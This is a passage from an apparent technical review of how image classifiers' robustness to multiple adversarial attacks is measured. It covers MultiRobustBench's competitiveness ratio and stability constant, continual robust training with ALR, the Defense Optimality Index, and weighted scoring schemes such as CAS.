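| l∞ noise | 50 | 45 | 90 | 35 | 70 |
| flow-field | 40 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 40 |
| average | – | 42 | 70 | 36 | 63 |
| worst | – | 4 | 10 | 16 | 40 |

Network A has the higher average CR, and network B has the higher worst-case CR. Network A's ratio for l2 noise is above 100 because it is more accurate than the specialist against that attack.

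Unlike mUAR, average CR divides by the specialist's accuracy before combining the sizes of a family, which gives hard attacks more influence. Adding network A's three accuracies before dividing gives it a score of 79 instead of 70. When Dai and colleagues tried adding first on their leaderboard, scores also rose, and the top three networks stayed in the same order.

### The stability constant

The second score concerns attacks slightly outside the defender's knowledge. A network trained on l2 noise up to 0.50 should not suddenly fail at 0.51, or against a different attack of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is its specialist's error rate. The stability constant is the largest value of

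|Acc(P₁) − Acc(P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where P₁ is an attack in the knowledge set, P₂ is any other attack in K, and their difficulties differ by at most α. The benchmark sets α to three percentage points. A lower constant is better.

Suppose network A trained on the l2 noise in the example, where the specialist's error is 30%. Suppose an elastic attack has a specialist error of 31%, and network A's accuracy under it is 17%. The accuracy gap is 60 points and the difficulty gap is 1 point, so this pair gives a value of 60. If the elastic specialist's error were 30.1%, the value would be 600, even with no change to network A.

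### The benchmark

K contains nine attack families at 20 sizes each, plus the case of no attack. The families are l1, l2 and l∞ noise, the flow-field attack (StAdv), the elastic attack, ReColorAdv, two JPEG attacks and attacks limited by LPIPS distance. For six of them, the largest sizes compare as follows with sizes common in other work:

| Family | Largest size in the benchmark | Common size |
|---|---|---|
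| l1 noise | 30 | 12 |
| l2 noise | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| l∞ noise | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| flow-field | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| LPIPS | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most of the noise attacks are therefore unusually strong. Only 18 of the 60 are within the usual limits.

To estimate Acc* for each attack, Dai and colleagues trained three small ResNet-18 networks and averaged their accuracies. They kept the version of each specialist that scored best on the test pictures, which makes the estimates slightly too high for that architecture. To save time on the networks under test, they used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for noise. They also used a binary search over the 20 attack sizes to find the smallest one that fooled the network, which takes at most five runs per picture.

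The 16 networks came from earlier papers. Six were trained on l2 or l∞ noise alone, and two of these also used extra synthetic pictures. Five were trained on all three norms. One was a PAT network. Three used variation regularisation, which penalises a network for giving different scores to two attacked versions of the same picture. The last was trained without attacks, using a method by Jin and Rinard that keeps the network's responses stable under small random noise. No network was trained on all nine families, so every defender had partial or no knowledge of the attacks.

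In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still covered only CIFAR-10, with the same nine families, 20 sizes and two rankings. Dai and colleagues had hoped to add other datasets but noted that the evaluation takes a lot of computation for large networks and for ImageNet. Other researchers still use the scores. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* compares its method with the leaderboard's networks by average CR and reports a gain on ResNet-18 and similar results on other architectures.

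### High averages and very low worst cases

The top three networks in each ranking in the 2023 paper were:

| Ranking | Training | Unaltered (%) | CR | Stability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average, 1st | three norms, extra pictures | 88.9 | 67.76 | 1,901 |
| average, 2nd | l2 noise, extra pictures | 91.8 | 65.44 | 458 |
| average, 3rd | three norms | 81.5 | 63.54 | 1,494 |
| worst case, 1st | LPIPS attacks, variation regularisation | 72.5 | 3.30 | 4,947 |
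| worst case, 2nd | LPIPS attacks (PAT) | 71.6 | 3.04 | 5,823 |
| worst case, 3rd | random noise only | 72.1 | 2.47 | 1.75 |

The best network on average reached about two-thirds of a specialist's accuracy. But for every network, at least one attack cut its accuracy to 3.3% of the specialist's or less. Dai and colleagues point out that this is worse than random guessing. A program that labels every picture "cat" is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set under any attack, so its worst-case CR is at least 10, about three times the best score on the leaderboard. (Such a program wouldn't be eligible, because the benchmark excludes networks whose gradients are zero.)

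In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues describe the 3.30 as 3.3% robustness, but it is the network's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's. If the specialist's accuracy was 50%, the network's was 1.65%.

Networks did worst against attacks that move pixels. Averaged over the 20 sizes, the best CR against the elastic attack was 38.48, from a network trained on l∞ noise, and the best against StAdv was 50.35, from the PAT network. Neither network was among the top three by average CR. According to Dai and colleagues' conference slides, spatial attacks also generally determine the worst-case scores.

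The choice of families probably raises the average scores of networks trained on noise. Three of the nine families are pixel noise, and two more add bounded noise to a picture's JPEG encoding. In Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, an l2-trained network held up better against a JPEG attack than against the l2 attack. A list with five spatial families and two kinds of noise could easily have a different leader.

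The gap between average and worst case is smaller when the attacks are all noise. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks in several norms. Their average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy under l∞ noise, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The l∞-trained networks were consistently weakest against l1 noise.

### Network size, training length and extra data

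To see how training choices affect the scores, Dai and colleagues trained their own networks on LPIPS attacks, l2 noise, l∞ noise and the three norms together. They tested these networks with noise attacks that take less compute than the leaderboard's, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

Smaller networks generally had better CR scores. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 beat ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with every kind of training, even though larger networks usually do better against the attack they train on. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks used in training. However, among the LPIPS-trained networks, larger ones tended to have better worst-case scores on StAdv and ReColorAdv.

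Longer training raised the average CR but lowered the worst-case CR. For the networks trained on l2 or l∞ noise, much of that drop came within the first 50 epochs. An untrained network's answers are unrelated to the picture, so about 10% of them are right under any attack. Training raises accuracy on most attacks but lowers it on a few. For the LPIPS-trained networks, the elastic attack caused the drop in worst-case CR, and adding that attack to the training made little difference.

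Adding a million synthetic training images raised average CR for all four kinds of training. The LPIPS-trained ResNet-18 reached 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call the best score so far, although they also say that using attacks that need less compute rules out that comparison. Worst-case CR stayed about the same with training on LPIPS attacks or l∞ noise, fell with training on l2 noise and rose with training on the three norms. The extra images made the LPIPS-trained network more robust to noise and JPEG attacks but considerably less robust to StAdv and ReColorAdv.

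### Problems with dividing by a specialist

The benchmark's specialists are small networks trained without extra data, so larger networks trained with more data can beat them easily. The leading l∞ network on RobustBench in April 2026 had an accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and Croce and Hein's small l∞ specialist had 48.1%. Compared with that specialist, the RobustBench network would have a CR of 153, and its average would still be 77 if its CR on a second attack were 0. Dai and colleagues consider it an advantage that the score reflects gains from better architectures, but these gains can offset complete failure on another attack. Capping each ratio at 100 would limit this effect.

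The worst-case CR is a minimum, so adding attacks to K can lower it but never raise it. The largest attack sizes probably determine it for many networks, because a network's accuracy often reaches zero at sizes where a specialist still gets some pictures right. The worst-case scores would have been the same or higher if the benchmark had stopped at the usual sizes, and most networks would probably have scored 0 if it had included much larger ones.

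The scores at the top of the worst-case ranking are also too close together for their order to mean much. Dai and colleagues tried another version of the score, which divides a network's lowest accuracy on any attack by the lowest accuracy of any specialist. The same three networks ranked highest, but in reverse order, with the one that had never trained on attacks in first place.

Even the worst-case CR is more lenient than a measure based on union accuracy, because it applies one attack to the whole test set instead of letting the attacker choose an attack for each picture. Dai and colleagues avoid union accuracy because one extremely hard attack can keep it near zero for every network. The CR corrects for this by dividing by the specialist's accuracy.

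More seriously, the stability constant can depend on tiny differences between the specialists' error rates. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a constant of 4,947 requires two attacks whose specialists' error rates differ by at most about 0.02 points, or two pictures in a test set of 10,000. Retraining the specialists would probably change their error rates by more than this, and could change the constant greatly. Such near-ties would also explain why changing α made almost no difference to the published constants. The leaderboard's website recommends comparing constants only between networks with the same training attacks, which helps because these networks may share the same near-tie.

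Jin and Rinard's network has a constant of 1.75, hundreds of times better than any other in the table, yet its worst-case CR is 2.47. Its knowledge set contains only unaltered pictures, so the constant compares its accuracy on those with its accuracy under very weak attacks, which raise a specialist's error by at most three points. The constant does not measure accuracy under the attacks that defeat the network. If α is lowered from three points to one, the constant falls to 0 because hardly any attacks are weak enough to compare. The program that always answers "cat" would also have a constant of 0, since its accuracy never changes.

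### When new attacks appear after deployment

The low worst-case scores led Dai and colleagues to argue in 2024 that no single network is likely to resist every current and future attack. They propose that defenders also plan how to update a network quickly after someone discovers a new attack. This makes the knowledge set a function of time, K(t), which grows with each discovery.

The goal, called continual adaptive robustness, sets two limits on the error rate and a grace period Δt after each new attack is discovered. During the grace period, a looser limit applies because the network has had no time to train on the new attack. Afterward, the stricter limit applies to all known attacks. A defender could meet the stricter limit by retraining from scratch after every discovery, but this takes a long time. Using one network trained for unforeseen attacks avoids this delay, but such networks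 are not robust enough.

This setting assumes that the defender learns exactly how the new attack works, for instance from a published paper. In a harder version, called adversarial resilience, the defender has only the attacked images that the classifier receives during use. These images have no labels, and an attacker could choose them to corrupt the update.

### Continual robust training

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, by some of the same researchers, tests a method for the first setting. The method starts with adversarial training on one attack and fine-tunes the network whenever a new attack appears.

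Fine-tuning on the new attack alone reduces robustness to earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained on l2 noise had 69.7% accuracy under that noise, which fell to 45.5% after ten epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv. Fine-tuning it next on l∞ noise lowered its StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* found that training on noise improved robustness to most non-noise attacks, but training on most of those attacks tended to reduce robustness to noise.

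One remedy is replay, which keeps the old attacks in the training. The researchers use Croce and Hein's method of sampling attacks in proportion to their error. Their own addition is a penalty based on a theorem about the difference in average loss between two attacks, L₁ and L₂:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (r₁ + r₂) + D

Here r₁ is the farthest the first attack can move the network's list of class scores, averaged over the pictures, and r₂ is the same for the second attack. If an attack changes the scores from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 1), it moves them by √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. M depends on the loss function, and D shrinks as the number of pictures grows. The theorem holds with high probability for a random sample of pictures.

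The penalty, adversarial l2 regularisation (ALR), adds λ · r to the training loss for the attack in use. The "l2" refers to the distance between scores, so ALR works with any attack. The theorem does not guarantee that ALR helps against new attacks, because training can only reduce r for attacks the defender already has. In the experiments, though, ALR raised the l2-trained network's accuracy under StAdv, an attack it had never seen, from 2.1% to 48.2%, and left its accuracy under l2 noise unchanged. Some of this gain could be due to gradient masking, because the StAdv test was a gradient search of only 20 steps, and penalising changes in the scores may make such searches less effective.

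The main test introduced four attacks one after another. The table gives union accuracy (%) over the attacks known at each stage for three ways of fine-tuning, including Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy:

| Known attacks | Sampling | Sampling with ALR | "Max" |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| l2, StAdv | 48.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 |
| l2, StAdv, l∞ | 29.0 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| l2, StAdv, l∞, ReColorAdv | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
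| hours for the last update | 2.3 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| hours in total | 15.7 | 26.9 | 26.8 |

ALR improved the sampling method by five to eight points at each update. But "max" fine-tuning without ALR ended with slightly higher union accuracy and took the same total time, because ALR doubled the length of the initial training. ALR's main advantages over "max" are shorter updates and higher accuracy on unaltered pictures (87.6% against 83.6%).

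Training from scratch on all four attacks with "max" reached 37.4% but took 61 hours. Random sampling from scratch took 13 hours and reached 30.8%. When a defender learns of the fourth attack, updating the ALR network therefore takes about a quarter as long as the fastest retraining and gives better union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

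Worst-case robustness to attacks not used in training remained low. The researchers tested networks trained on a single kind of noise against 12 attacks, including the eight from the revised ImageNet-UA. Without a penalty, union accuracy was 0.1% for the l2-trained network and 1.3% for the l∞-trained one. The highest union accuracy with any penalty tested was 8.4%. That penalty used random noise instead of attacks, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85.5% to 78.0%. Union accuracy often fell when the researchers used random-noise penalties during fine-tuning.

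## Ranking networks by whole robustness curves: the 2026 Defense Optimality Index

MultiRobustBench's scores depend on which 20 sizes it tests for each attack family. Scionis and colleagues don't have to choose sizes, because they measure the smallest change to each picture that fools the network. The sizes of these changes give the network's whole robustness curve, and the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) condenses the curve into one number per norm. They ranked 30 networks this way under l0, l1, l2 and l∞ noise.

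### Why a single attack size can mislead

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed treating robustness as a function of attack size, which few papers did at the time. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one attack size.

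They also measured four small CIFAR-10 networks under l∞ noise at three sizes, all of them common in the literature. The accuracies (%) were:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| a provable defence by Wong and Kolter | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| wide margins with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| MMR-Universal | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest perturbation size and last at the largest. Risse and colleagues prove that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse any number of times as the size grows. For any two lists with no size in common, they show that a dataset and two classifiers exist where one classifier is more robust at every size on the first list and the other at every size on the second. The proof places data points at chosen distances from each classifier's decision boundary so that the robustness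 curves cross wherever the ranking has to change.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

AutoAttack looks for any harmful change within a fixed limit. A minimum-norm attack has no limit and looks for the smallest harmful change, as ManiFool does for rotations and shifts:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the network mislabels x + δ

Each picture x then has a distance d(x), which is zero if the network already gets it wrong. The robustness curve is

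ρ(ε) = the share of pictures with d(x) > ε

If the distances for five pictures are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at size 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.

An attack can miss the smallest harmful change, so the measured distances may be too long and the curve too high. Running many attacks and keeping the shortest distance for each picture gives a lower curve, called the attack frontier. The idea comes from Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench* (2025), who ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They scored each attack by its optimality:

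(rectangle − area under the attack's curve) / (rectangle − area under the frontier)

The rectangle's height is the network's clean accuracy, and its width is the size at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose that clean accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at size 2, so the rectangle's area is 1.8. If the area under the frontier is 0.8 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.9, the attack's optimality is (1.8 − 0.9)/(1.8 − 0.8), or 90%.

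No attack reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best optimality ranged from 92.9% under l2 to 98.4% under l0. Software mattered a great deal too. The improved PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% under l1 in its original code but 26% in another library. That library starts the attack from five random points by default, which used up the permitted number of queries before the attack could try smaller sizes. (A query is one forward or backward pass through the network.)

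Different attacks work best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues combine several. They also convert AutoAttack's improved PGD into a minimum-norm attack, which tightens its limit on perturbation size after each success and loosens it after each failure. Running every attack in their pool would take too many queries, so a greedy program divides a fixed total among the attacks. At each step, it makes the addition that raises average optimality most per query. If 300 more queries for one attack would add 0.6 points and 100 more for another would add 0.3, the program adds the 100 queries.

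The program built its combinations on 17 networks, and the researchers tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per picture, the combination's optimality matched or beat AutoAttack's on all 13 networks under l1, on 12 under l2 and on 10 under l∞. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so the researchers ran it at ten perturbation sizes and joined the results with straight lines. This may slightly understate AutoAttack's optimality, because a straight line lies above the true curve wherever the curve sags between two points.

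### The defense frontier and the DOI

The defense frontier reverses the idea. For each picture, it keeps the longest distance that any network in the pool achieves:

d_def(x) = max of d(x) over all the networks

These distances have a robustness curve of their own, and the DOI compares areas:

DOI = 100 × (area under the network's curve) / (area under the frontier's curve)

A picture with a distance of 0.6 counts towards the curve at every size below 0.6, so the area under a curve is simply the average distance. The DOI is therefore the network's average distance as a percentage of the frontier's. Here are two invented networks and four pictures, with distances in the l2 norm:

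| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Average | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 56 |
| Network B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 75 |
| Defense frontier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 100 |

Network A's curve stays at 75% up to size 0.6 and then drops to zero, so the area under it is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Network B's curve is at 100% up to 0.2, then 50% up to 0.8, then 25% up to 1.2, so the area under it is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

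At the usual l2 size of 0.5, network A has 75% accuracy and network B has 50%, but network B has the higher DOI because it resists very large changes to two of the pictures. The DOI needs no reference size, but it gives a range of very large sizes the same weight as an equally wide range of small ones.

The frontier is also higher than the better of the two curves. At attack size 0.5 it is 100%, because for each picture at least one network withstands the attack. A network can score 100 only if it is the most robust in the pool on every picture. The DOI can never exceed 100, unlike MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio.

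### How rankings change with size and norm

Scionis and colleagues ranked real networks with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes per norm to see how much the choice of size matters. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. Under l∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two.

Some changes in ranking are unavoidable if the range of attack sizes is wide enough. At tiny sizes, the ranking nearly matches the one by clean accuracy. At very large sizes, most networks are near zero, so a few of the 1,000 test pictures can decide several places. The changes that matter most for a leaderboard are those near or above its reference size. Under l∞, the researchers report only one pair of networks that swaps places above that size, on ImageNet, but their scores suggest there are more. The CIFAR-10 network C6 is about a point behind two others at 8/255 but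 about four DOI points ahead of both, so its curve must be higher than theirs somewhere, most likely at larger sizes.

The choice of norm matters much more. These are the DOI scores of six CIFAR-10 networks, with their ranks among the 20 in brackets:

| Network | Trained on | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | l∞ | 36.0 (13) | 25.5 (14) | 54.2 (16) | 87.7 (1) |
| C8 | l1 | 63.4 (3) | 81.9 (1) | 73.9 (3) | 43.3 (16) |
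| C9 | l1, l2 and l∞ | 64.6 (2) | 60.0 (3) | 60.4 (7) | 45.6 (15) |
| C10 | l∞ | 23.5 (19) | 24.2 (16) | 56.4 (13) | 70.7 (9) |
| C11 | l2 | 50.1 (5) | 64.1 (2) | 82.0 (1) | 54.5 (12) |
| C16 | l0 | 72.2 (1) | 17.3 (18) | 19.9 (18) | 13.5 (18) |

C6 ranks first under l∞ but in the bottom half under every other norm. C9, which Maini and colleagues trained with multi steepest descent, does well under l0 and l1 but ranks only fifteenth under l∞.

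C9's fifteenth place is weak evidence against joint training, because C9 is a small network from 2020 and C6 is a newer one trained with generated pictures. In Maini and colleagues' comparison, joint training lowered l∞ accuracy by less than three points. C10 and C11 are a fairer comparison because they come from the same paper and both use ResNet-18. C11, trained on l2 noise, scores 16 points lower than C10 under l∞ but 26 to 40 points higher under the other three norms. C11 also beats the jointly trained C9 under every norm except l0.

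### ImageNet networks that do well under every norm

The ImageNet results look quite different. Three of the ten networks rank in the top four under all four norms:

| Network | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I4 | 73.8 (1) | 81.6 (1) | 86.3 (1) | 79.5 (3) |
| I9 | 68.5 (3) | 74.1 (2) | 82.8 (2) | 83.9 (1) |
| I10 | 68.2 (4) | 69.3 (4) | 80.6 (3) | 82.0 (2) |
| I1 | 21.3 (6) | 21.9 (6) | 41.2 (6) | 74.1 (5) |

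All three come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) and were trained only against l∞ noise. I1 was also trained against l∞ noise, and its l∞ score is not far behind I4's, but its l1 score is less than a third as high. The training norm therefore can't explain the difference in l1 scores.

Architecture explains part of it. Many recent networks begin by cutting the picture into separate square blocks and turning each block into a list of numbers. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a few layers of small overlapping filters, called a convolutional stem. They tried both versions of a network called ConvNeXt-T and added improvements to the training one at a time. The table gives accuracy (%) at sizes of 4/255 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1:

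| Training on l∞ noise | Blocks: l∞ | l2 | l1 | Stem: l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from random weights | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 19.7 |
| with heavily altered pictures as well | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 24.6 |
| for 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

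In the first row, the stem adds 11 points under l2 and 10 under l1 and hardly changes l∞ accuracy. In the third row, training on heavily altered pictures (mixed together, distorted or partly erased) raises l∞ accuracy by about five points in both versions. It lowers accuracy under each of the other norms by about four points in the version with blocks, but raises it by about five points in the version with the stem. Singh and colleagues leave open why the same change to the training produces a trade-off in one architecture but not in a very similar one.

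Their comparison with earlier work also includes a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer that Bai and colleagues had trained on l∞ noise for the same number of epochs. The two had almost the same accuracy under l∞ (35.5% for the ResNet and 36.6% for the transformer), but the transformer's accuracy was much higher under l2 (41.4% compared with 18.2%) and l1 (21.8% compared with 3.9%).

Scale helps under several norms too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large vision transformer that beat the previous ImageNet records by 11.4 points under l∞, 14.2 under l2 and 12.9 under l1. In the results they published with their code, the same network has an accuracy of 71.0% under l∞, 70.4% under l2, 46.7% under l1 and 83.9% on unaltered pictures.

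### What this means for the trade-off

These results rule out the simplest form of the trade-off claim, that any gain under one norm must cause a loss under another. They are consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, and would be even if it applied beyond the artificial data it was proved for. The theorem limits the sum of two accuracies for the best possible classifier, so a network below that limit can improve under both attacks at once. The simultaneous gains show that the earlier ImageNet networks were not at any such limit, but they don't show whether one exists.

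The DOI can't settle this, because all ten networks in the ImageNet pool had only l∞ training, and the l1 frontier is the best robustness these networks reached under l1. I4's 81.6 under l1 therefore shows that it is close to the best of these ten, but gives little indication of how close it would be to a network trained for l1.

On ImageNet, specializing in one attack still reduces robustness to others. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a small l∞-trained vision transformer on l1 noise of size 255 for one epoch. Its l1 accuracy rose from 2.7% to 33.9%, but its l∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 25.2%. Turning Gowal and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network into an l1 specialist in the same way cut its l∞ accuracy by almost half, to 33.9%. One epoch (three on CIFAR-10) may be too short to find weights that keep both kinds of robustness, so the loss could be smaller with longer training.

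Overall, the evidence suggests that for a given architecture and training set, specialising in one norm usually reduces robustness to others somewhat, while better architectures and more training can raise robustness to all of them together.

### Limits of the index

A DOI score depends on the pool, but the order of the networks within a norm does not. Suppose a third network joins the invented example and withstands changes of up to 2.4 on picture 4. The frontier's average rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the scores of networks A and B fall from 56 and 75 to 37.5 and 50. Both scores have the same divisor, so network B stays ahead. Stronger attacks also change the divisor, which can raise a network's score. When Scionis and colleagues raised the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000, C9's score under l0 rose from 60.8 to 64.6, because the frontier fell proportionally more than C9's own curve.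 Most rankings still stayed the same.

Unlike AutoAttack, the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the distances measured for a network with masked gradients could be far too long. That would raise the network's score and also push up the frontier, which lowers the other networks' scores. The DOI can also underrate a network. C14 comes last under all four norms, with scores between 1.2 and 8.4, but its designers meant it to reject inputs that it classifies with low confidence. Croce and Hein note that it isn't robust without that option, which the DOI doesn't account for.

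The perturbation sizes also need an upper limit that makes sense to a person. Risse and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes that are 0.27 apart in the l∞ norm. Noise of half that size, about four times the usual limit, can turn both into the same picture, so no classifier can label both correctly. The DOI includes every size up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, whether or not the original label would still be right.

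The index does not cover rotations or warps. In principle it could, because the method needs only a distance for each picture, and Scionis and colleagues mention non-norm changes as a possible extension. For now, there is only indirect evidence that robustness across norms helps against other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight attacks that none of them had trained on, including patches, artificial snow and elastic distortions. Their network trained on l1 and l∞ noise had a union accuracy of 15.9%, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on a single norm and 8.0% for one with perceptual adversarial training.

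The DOI gives one score per norm and no rule for combining them. To show how a user could save queries, Scionis and colleagues compare C9 with C6 under l∞. C9's curve is already below C6's after 4,000 queries, and more queries can only lower it, so they discard C9. But under l1, C9's score is more than twice C6's.

Averaging the four scores would make the ranking depend again on which networks are in the pool. Suppose one network scores 80 under l∞ and 40 under l1, and another scores 50 and 76. Their averages are 60 and 63. If someone then adds an l1 specialist that doubles the l1 frontier, the l1 scores fall to 20 and 38 and the averages to 50 and 44, so the order reverses even though neither network has changed.

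## Weighted and multi-criteria scores

Combining a network's scores under several norms requires deciding how much each norm counts. A weighted score makes this choice explicit by multiplying the robust accuracy under each attack by a weight, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the weights. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* scores networks this way on 21 attacks. Three are l1, l2 and l∞ noise at the usual CIFAR-10 sizes, each with a weight of 6. The other 18 each have a weight of 1 and include artificial fog and snow, elastic distortions, colour changes and an attack limited by perceptual distance.

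### Training as a bandit problem

The paper's training method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler at several slot machines who must balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. At each step, CAS picks one attack, trains the network on it and updates that attack's reward.

The reward has two parts. The first measures how quickly the loss under the attack has fallen over its recent uses. The second measures the effect on other attacks. Suppose the loss under fog falls from 2.0 to 1.8 between two uses of fog, and the elastic attack made up three of the ten training steps in between. The elastic attack then gets 30% of the credit, 0.3 × ln(2.0/1.8) or about 0.03, multiplied by fog's weight. Each attack gets a selection score of

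exp(α · reward) + √(2 · ln N / n)

where N is the number of choices so far, n is how often CAS has chosen this attack, and α is a constant. The second term favours attacks that it has rarely tried. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to this score times the attack's weight.

The second part of the reward accounts for attacks interfering with each other. The researchers fine-tuned an l∞-trained network on eleven attacks one after another, for three epochs each, and recorded how each round changed accuracy under all eleven. Training on l1 noise or Gabor (striped) noise helped against many other attacks, while training on JPEG attacks lowered accuracy the most. Training on l∞ noise helped against l2 noise, but training on l2 noise hurt robustness to l∞ noise. The changes add up to −35.5 points, an average loss of about 0.3 points per pair of attacks. Each round seems to have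 started with the network from the previous round, so a different order might have given different results.

### How the weights change the ranking

The next table has CIFAR-10 results (in %) for CAS and five other ways of fine-tuning the same network. PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack at every step and removes the parts that conflict. "Fixed order" cycles through the attacks. The last column is recalculated to give all 21 attacks the same weight.

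| Training | Three kinds of noise | Other 18 attacks | Published weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 53.78 | 50.36 | 52.07 | 50.85 |
| CAS | 52.91 | 50.67 | 51.79 | 50.99 |
| E-AT | 52.86 | 50.14 | 51.50 | 50.53 |
| "avg" | 53.47 | 49.46 | 51.46 | 50.03 |
| SAT | 53.81 | 49.00 | 51.41 | 49.69 |
| fixed order | 53.95 | 48.51 | 51.23 | 49.29 |

PCGrad leads CAS by 0.28 points with the published weights, and CAS leads by 0.14 points with equal weights. The two tie when each kind of noise has a weight of about 2.1. The fixed order ranks first when only noise is counted, but last with either set of weights. The choice of weights also changes which method leads on CIFAR-100, where PCGrad is ahead 28.14 to 27.99 with the published weights and CAS is ahead 27.10 to 26.95 with equal weights.

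Both CIFAR-10 gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of CAS's score over five runs, which is 0.35 points. The results therefore don't show whether CAS or PCGrad is more robust, and their order depends only on the weights. The difference in speed is much clearer, since CAS took 2,408 seconds on average and PCGrad took 47,824. CAS scores higher than E-AT on both groups of attacks, so it stays ahead however the groups are weighted, though its lead under noise is only 0.05 points.

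It isn't obvious which weights are neutral. The published weights give the three noise attacks the same total as the 18 other attacks, since 3 × 6 = 18 × 1. Weighting every attack equally would reduce the share of noise from a half to a seventh, and adding more weather effects would reduce it further. An attack's size also affects how much it matters. An attack too weak to fool any network would add about the same amount to every score and hardly affect the ranking, whatever its weight. The researchers adjusted the sizes of most of the 18 other attacks until the l∞-trained starting network had between 20% and 60% accuracy under them.

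The weights affect training as well as the score. The researchers also trained CAS with noise weights of 1, 3 and 12 and concluded that overall robust accuracy stays stable. But they calculated each network's average using the weights it was trained with, so the averages aren't comparable. If all four networks are scored with a noise weight of 6, those trained with weights of 1, 3, 6 and 12 get 51.7%, 52.5%, 51.8% and 51.2%. The network trained with a weight of 3 scores higher than both the one trained with 6 and PCGrad.

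### What a weight can mean

A weighted average is the accuracy to expect if attacks arrive at fixed rates and the weights match those rates. Under the published weights, each kind of noise would make up a sixth of all attacks and fog one thirty-sixth. The paper gives noise more weight because attackers can control it precisely. For SVHN, a set of street-view photographs of house numbers, it instead gives the weight of 6 to snow, blur and fog, to simulate autonomous driving. Neither reason explains why the weight should be 6 instead of 2 or 10.

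The fog in this test is an attack that searches for the most harmful pattern, so unlike natural fog, it has no fixed frequency to measure. If a network is weak against l1 noise, an attacker who can choose will use l1 noise every time.

A weighted average can hide a network's weakness to one attack. With the published weights, if a network's accuracy under l1 noise falls from 50% to 0%, its score drops by 8.3 points. An average accuracy gain of 16.7 points on the 18 lightly weighted attacks would cancel this loss.

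### Twenty-three metrics and no total

Other researchers add criteria besides accuracy. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, propose 23 metrics and report them side by side, with no combined score. Some describe the test pictures, such as how visible the changes are and how much of each neuron's normal output range the pictures cover. Others describe the network's answers, including its accuracy under several attacks, its accuracy on blurred or snowy pictures, and its average confidence in the wrong class after a successful attack. A third group describes the network's internal behaviour and its decision boundary. One of these, noise insensitivity, is the average of

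|loss on the changed picture − loss on the original| / l∞ size of the change

so a lower value means a more stable network.

Two metrics in the third group measure the distance to the decision boundary. Empirical boundary distance moves each picture in a set of random directions until the label changes and keeps the shortest distance. The second version counts the steps that a gradient attack needs. Guo and colleagues' ImageNet results show how much the two can differ. (TRADES is the form of adversarial training that Rowe and colleagues used, and logit pairing encourages similar class scores for the original and attacked pictures.)

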